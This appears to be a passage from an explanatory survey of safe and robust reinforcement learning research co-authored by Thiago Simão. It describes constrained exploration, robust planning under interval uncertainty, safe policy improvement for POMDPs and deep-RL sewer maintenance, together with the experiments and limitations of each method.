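Costs need not follow a normal distribution. If most episodes have low costs and a few have very high ones, the formula may underestimate the risk. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) therefore added a version that uses quantile regression, which estimates the cost that a given share of episodes will stay below and assumes no particular distribution. In simulated tests, both versions behaved safely when costs were roughly normal. The quantile version was more cautious and controlled risk better in complex environments.

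The term "worst-case" overstates the protection, since a single episode can still exceed the limit when the average of the worst 10% does not. The method also doesn't guarantee that the agent will satisfy the constraint during training. Yang and colleagues say that an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot strictly satisfy the constraint while it explores.

### Learning from images

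The methods so far assume that the agent can observe everything it needs. But a robot with a camera sees only what is in front of it, and each image contains thousands of numbers. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to compress the images and past actions into a short list of numbers, the latent state. The network learns to predict the next image, the reward and the safety cost from this state. An actor then uses the latent state to choose actions, while one critic estimates the reward and another estimates the cost.

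Earlier methods adjusted the safety weight using the safety critic's estimates. Hogewind and colleagues found that errors in those estimates were large enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies, so they adjusted the weight using the actual safety cost of each training episode instead.

They tested the method, Safe SLAC, on six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot problems, with three runs per task and a cost limit of 25 per episode. It ended training with a safe policy on nearly all of them. On a task with a four-legged robot, it earned far more reward than the other methods but slightly exceeded the cost limit. Tripling the speed at which the safety weight adjusts made the robot significantly safer but reduced its reward. On another task, where the robot has to push a box that blocks its camera, it stayed safe but hardly learned to do the task.

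The closest competitor, LAMBDA, plans using pessimistic predictions of cost. On the same hardware, Safe SLAC took 10 hours and 14 minutes to train for a million steps on one task, while LAMBDA took 13 hours and 20 minutes. On a harder task, Safe SLAC needed about 40% more experience to match LAMBDA's reward, but then exceeded it.

There is no proof of safety, and "safe" here describes the policy at the end of training. Training begins with 60,000 steps of random actions, which would rule out starting on a real robot.

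### Learning safety in the laboratory first

The agent can instead make its mistakes in a laboratory, but its eventual task may not be known yet. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) therefore train a first policy, the guide, without a task. The guide receives the safety cost and a reward for exploring, so it learns to explore widely while avoiding unsafe behavior.

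Once the real task is known, a second policy, the student, starts to learn it. The student controls the robot at the start of each episode. As soon as the robot incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also earns extra reward for choosing actions the guide would likely choose, and this extra reward shrinks as the student becomes safer.

Yang and colleagues prove that any policy that is safe in the laboratory is also safe in the real task, under three assumptions:

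- The available actions are the same in both places.
- The real cost limit is at least as high as the one in the laboratory.
- If two real situations look the same to the guide, each action leads to the same expected future cost in both, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards.

This theorem covers only the guide acting alone, not episodes that the student begins and the guide finishes, so the evidence for the combined method is experimental.

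They ran three Safety Gym navigation tasks ten times each. The easiest had one hazard in a fixed place and a cost limit of 5. The next had a car among four hazards and four vases, with a limit of 8. In the hardest, eight hazards and a vase changed position every episode. Its limit was 25, which allows 25 unsafe steps in an episode of up to 1,000 steps.

Only guided exploration and EGPO stayed within the limits throughout training on all three tasks. EGPO relied on an expert already trained for the actual task, and the policy it learned was not safe without that expert. Guided exploration produced a student that could work safely alone.

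Starting from a policy trained in the laboratory was not enough to prevent violations, and sometimes made learning worse. Handing control to the student on a fixed schedule also failed on the two harder tasks. The student broke the constraint early on when it collected all the data itself. When the guide collected all the data, the robot was safe, but the student never learned a safe, high-reward policy.

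The comparison leaves out the experience needed to train the guide. That is reasonable if one guide serves many tasks, but for a single task, this experience could be a large part of the total. The third assumption is a bigger concern because a real floor may be more slippery than the one in the laboratory.

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) address this in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They train the agent in the laboratory to withstand changes in how the environment responds to its actions, and prove that it remains safe after it leaves the laboratory, under what they call a mild assumption. In their experiments, the resulting policies stayed safe in environments with different dynamics. Nobody can make an agent robust to every change, so a user still has to judge whether the proof covers the real environment.

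Another option is to choose the training tasks more carefully. In an ordinary curriculum, an early task may be easy to score well on but still dangerous. In *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Koprulu, Simão, Jansen and Topcu begin with the tasks that cause the fewest safety violations, even if other tasks offer more reward. Their agents reached the best performance and broke the constraints less than agents trained with existing curricula or simple safe versions of them. Because the result is experimental and shows only a reduction in violations, the method is better suited to training where a few mistakes are tolerable than to the dam.

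## Deciding with an uncertain model or a hidden state

AlwaysSafe plans with a range for each transition probability because limited experience is not enough to determine the exact value. Much of Simão's work since he joined Jansen's group concerns how an agent should act when it knows only such ranges, and when it also cannot see the state.

### Ranges instead of single estimates

A range can express epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. Suppose engineers know only that a self-driving car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) see no justification for assigning probabilities to the weights in that range until the engineers weigh the car. The engineers can instead plan using the whole range.

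In one of their examples, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. If the first state is the goal, the worst-case probability of reaching it is 0.6 rather than 0.5, because the two probabilities must sum to 1 and the second can be at most 0.4. The best case is 0.8.

Now add a second action that reaches the goal with a known probability of 0.65. A program with a single estimate of 0.7 for the first action would choose the first. A robust program compares the worst cases, 0.6 and 0.65, and chooses the second. Over many steps, it looks for the policy π that solves

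max over π of ( min over M in the uncertainty set of E[ total reward of π in M ] )

Researchers often describe this as a game in which the agent chooses the actions and an imaginary opponent, "nature", chooses the probabilities. Solving the game efficiently usually requires assuming that nature chooses separately for every state and action. This can make the policy too cautious, because nature may make the car heavy on one hill and light on the next, even though the real car's weight stays the same all day.

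### Learning the ranges from data

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper Simão co-wrote, start with wide intervals and improve them:

1. The user states which transitions are possible. Each uncertain one gets an interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999.
2. The program computes a robust policy and its worst-case performance. The user can stop here if that is good enough.
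3. Otherwise, the program explores with a policy that assumes the most favorable probabilities in the intervals.
4. It updates the intervals with the new data and returns to step 2.

Each interval has a lower and an upper weight, which express how many earlier observations it is worth. If the agent takes an action N more times and reaches a given state k times, each end of that state's interval moves to

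new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N)

Here n is the upper weight if the new data agree with the old bounds on that side, and the lower weight if they conflict.

Suppose the water at the dam rises with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and this interval carries the weight of 10 to 100 observations. If the water rises in 9 of the next 20 hours, the interval narrows to about 0.41–0.49. If it rises in only 4, the data conflict with the lower bound, so that bound uses the weight of 10 and falls to 0.27. The upper bound still uses the weight of 100, provided no other outcome exceeds its own upper bound, and falls only to 0.45, so the interval widens.

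These intervals converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data, but they have no guarantee when data is limited. Suilen and colleagues also tried intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, and state that these contain the whole true model with a chosen probability. Their printed formula does not support that claim, because covering many transitions at once requires wider intervals and the formula instead divides the margin of error by the number of transitions. For 180 transitions with 100 observations each and an error rate of 1%, the usual correction gives a margin of about 0.23, while the printed formula gives 0.0009.

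The experiments covered six small problems, with 100 repetitions each. Suilen and colleagues modified one of the competing methods, an established RL algorithm called UCRL2 that explores optimistically, to return robust policies. In every problem, their updating intervals were the first to produce an optimal policy. In a chain of 30 states, where a failed move sends the agent back to the start, both methods chose wrong actions for a time. The updating intervals recovered after about 100 trajectories, while UCRL2 needed about 100,000.

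That comparison puts UCRL2 at a disadvantage because the algorithm is designed to collect reward while it learns. Its margins also grow with the number of states. In the 30-state chain, the margin for an action stays above 1, too wide to rule out any probability, until the agent has tried that action more than 6,000 times in the same state.

The updating intervals have a clearer advantage when the environment changes. Suilen and colleagues swapped the chain's probabilities partway through learning, so that the best action became the worst. They also capped the weights to stop old data from outweighing new data. Only the updating intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the swap. A lower cap made them adapt faster but converge more slowly when nothing changes.

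### Improving a policy when the state is hidden

An agent that sees only part of the state needs memory as well as good estimates. Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023) extended SPIBB to this case in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*. They assume the old policy is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory states. The controller chooses an action based on its current memory state and the latest observation, then updates its memory. For example, following the rule "replace the pump after two high readings in a row" requires memory of one earlier reading.

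The method treats each pair of memory state and observation as a fully visible state. It counts how often one pair leads to another, and SPIBB then improves the policy as usual. In *Reliable Offline RL in POMDPs*, Simão suggests using this for maintenance. A company with inspection logs from an old machine could compute a better schedule for a new one, using the old schedule as the behavior policy.

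The proof assumes that a limited memory is enough: every long history must be equivalent to a short one, with the same expected rewards and the same chances of what follows. The loss then stays, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

ζ = (4Vmax/(1 − γ)) √( (2/m) log( 2|N||Z||A| 2^|Z| / δ ) ) − estimated improvement

where |N| is the number of memory states, |Z| the number of possible observations and m the SPIBB threshold. The exponent is |Z| because the controller's own rule determines the next memory state, so only the next observation is uncertain. With 100 memory states and 10 observations, the term is 2^10, whereas ordinary SPIBB would have 2^1000.

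Simão and colleagues tested SPIBB on three standard problems, using 500 logs of each size, with sizes ranging from 1 to 10,000 trajectories. In a maze where remembering two observations is almost enough, SPIBB reliably beat the old policy even with a threshold of 5. Only the average of the worst 1% of results showed a drop. An ordinary learner without the safeguard did worse than the old policy on small logs, even on average.

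No finite memory satisfies the assumption in the other two problems. In one, a voicemail system must save or delete a message without knowing what the user wants. It can ask, for a reward of −1, but the answer is unreliable. The reward is 5 for a correct choice, −10 for wrongly saving and −20 for wrongly deleting. When the old policy had no memory beyond the latest observation, the new one could be considerably worse, and raising the threshold did not fix this.

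This happens because randomness can partly replace memory. A deterministic policy without memory always responds to the same answer in the same way, so it must either act on the first answer or keep asking as long as that answer repeats. A random policy can ask a few times on average and then act. SPIBB copies the old policy's randomness only where data are scarce, so with plenty of data it settled on a deterministic policy that earned less. Letting the new policy remember one more observation made the improvement reliable again. The user therefore has to judge how much memory the problem needs, even with a larger log.

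### Paying to look

An agent can sometimes find out the hidden state at a cost, for example by sending a camera through a sewer. In *Act-Then-Measure*, Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) study agents that choose at every step both an action and whether to observe the exact resulting state at a cost c.

Planning for every possible sequence of looking and not looking takes a lot of computation. Their shortcut is to choose the action as if the agent will learn the state right afterwards, and only then decide whether to look. Suppose the agent will be in one state with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, each state has a different action that earns 1, and looking reduces the reward by c. Without looking, the agent chooses the action for the likelier state and earns 0.8 on average. If it looks, it earns 1 − c, so it should look if c is at most 0.2.

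Krale and colleagues prove that, when the agent knows the model, the shortcut loses at most c per step, or c/(1 − γ) in total after discounting. They also give an example in which it loses exactly that much. The bound can be weak. In their larger experiments, where c = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, it equals 1, the entire reward for reaching the goal.

Those experiments used a frozen lake, a grid on which the agent must avoid holes. On a 4 × 4 lake where each move had a 50% chance of carrying the agent two squares instead of one, two versions of their learning algorithm measured about three times per episode and earned averages of 0.75 and 0.65 after subtracting measurement costs. Two earlier methods, which never measured, earned 0.41 and 0.40. When the ice could also send the agent sideways, all four methods earned almost nothing. The averages come from only five repetitions.

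All this assumes that the agent can learn the right probabilities. Krale, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty*, found that being less sure of them can make a robust agent look less often. In a simplified version of their example, the agent ends up in an unlucky state with probability p and otherwise in a lucky one. A risky action earns 1 in the lucky state and loses 1 in the unlucky one, while a safe action earns 0 in both. Looking reduces the return by 0.2. An agent that looks takes the risky action only in the lucky state, so its expected return is (1 − p) − 0.2.

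| What the agent knows about p | Worst case | Return from looking in that case | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Look |
| Between 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | Play safe without looking |

If p is really 0.5, the second agent gives up an expected gain of 0.3. It plans as if bad luck were nearly certain, so it has little to find out. Krale and colleagues consider this pessimism sensible against a real adversary, but not when the range only reflects a lack of data.

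Their remedy, measurement leniency, keeps the cautious actions but lets the agent also measure whenever doing so is worthwhile under a less pessimistic model. Each extra measurement lowers the reward by at most c, so the worst-case loss is again at most c/(1 − γ).

Krale and colleagues tested this in a winding maze with agents that planned for more uncertainty than the environment usually had. Lenient agents, which used an average or optimistic model, did slightly worse when the environment was nearly as bad as they had planned for, and better when it was milder. In a simulated drone problem with 39,204 states, leniency made no significant difference. The robust methods reached the goal more often than a simpler planner that used the worst-case model, but they incurred more penalties for observing and scored slightly lower overall. The researchers leave open whether leniency matters in realistic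 settings.

They also assume that measuring affects only what the agent knows. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) instead lets a measurement change the next state, so measuring too often can do harm later.

### Planning for the worst without seeing the state

Agents often cannot buy a perfect view of the state. A robust POMDP combines a hidden state with an uncertainty set, so its policy needs memory and also has to withstand the worst model. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, with Simão among the co-authors, alternate between the two sides of the game:

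1. Pick one model from the uncertainty set and compute a good policy for it.
2. Run that policy in simulation and train a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of past observations, to imitate it.
3. Extract a finite-state controller from the network.
4. Calculate the controller's exact worst-case cost over the whole uncertainty set.
5. Use a linear program to find a model that is worst for this controller, and return to step 1 with that model.

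The network learns how much memory to use, so nobody has to fix the controller's size in advance. The method uses a controller because researchers can calculate its worst case, whereas they can only estimate a network's performance by simulation. A round of training may not improve on the previous one, so the program keeps the best controller it has found. That controller's worst-case cost is guaranteed as long as the true model lies in the uncertainty set.

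On four test problems, the method produced more robust policies than versions trained on a fixed model or on random models from the set. It was also competitive with a leading solver that needs the memory size to be set in advance. Giving that solver more memory sometimes made its results worse, because it then had more variables to optimize.

In *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs*, Krale, Bovy and colleagues, including Simão, (2025) show that in some robust POMDPs an agent can find an optimal policy by preparing for only a limited set of opponents. A solver may therefore score well on such a problem even if it could not cope with a nature that uses more elaborate strategies. They built three problems that require the agent to consider those strategies, and confirmed that solvers that assume a naive opponent fail on them. They also evaluate a fixed policy by turning nature's side of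 the game into an ordinary MDP, and adapt two known upper bounds to show how far a policy might be from the best possible.

Other researchers have studied related problems. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) seeks one controller that works for every model in a large but finite set. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculate how robust a finished policy is to errors in the sensor model, such as those caused by a sensor drifting out of calibration. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) explicitly treats the contest with nature as a game. Its objectives concern endless behavior, such as a robot repeatedly returning to its charger.

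### Dutch sewer pipes

Sewer maintenance suits this research because the pipes are underground and inspections cost money. In *Maintenance Strategies for Sewer Pipes with Multi-State Degradation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Lisandro Jimenez-Roa, Simão and colleagues studied a sewer network in the Netherlands. They modeled how damage along a single pipe progresses at random through several levels of severity, then trained a deep RL agent to decide on maintenance. The agent receives the model's forecast of further damage as part of the state, so it can act before the pipe gets worse.

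The learned policy cost less than simpler maintenance rules. Such rules commonly involve repairing a pipe when it reaches a certain condition, on a fixed schedule or only after it fails. The agent mostly left newer pipes alone and intervened earlier on older ones to prevent failures.

These savings come from simulated pipes, and the agent has not been used on a real sewer. The study also covers individual pipes, whereas a city has to divide one budget and a limited number of repair crews among thousands of them. It leaves partial observability to future work, so the agent does not have to deal with the hidden damage that makes real sewers hard to maintain.
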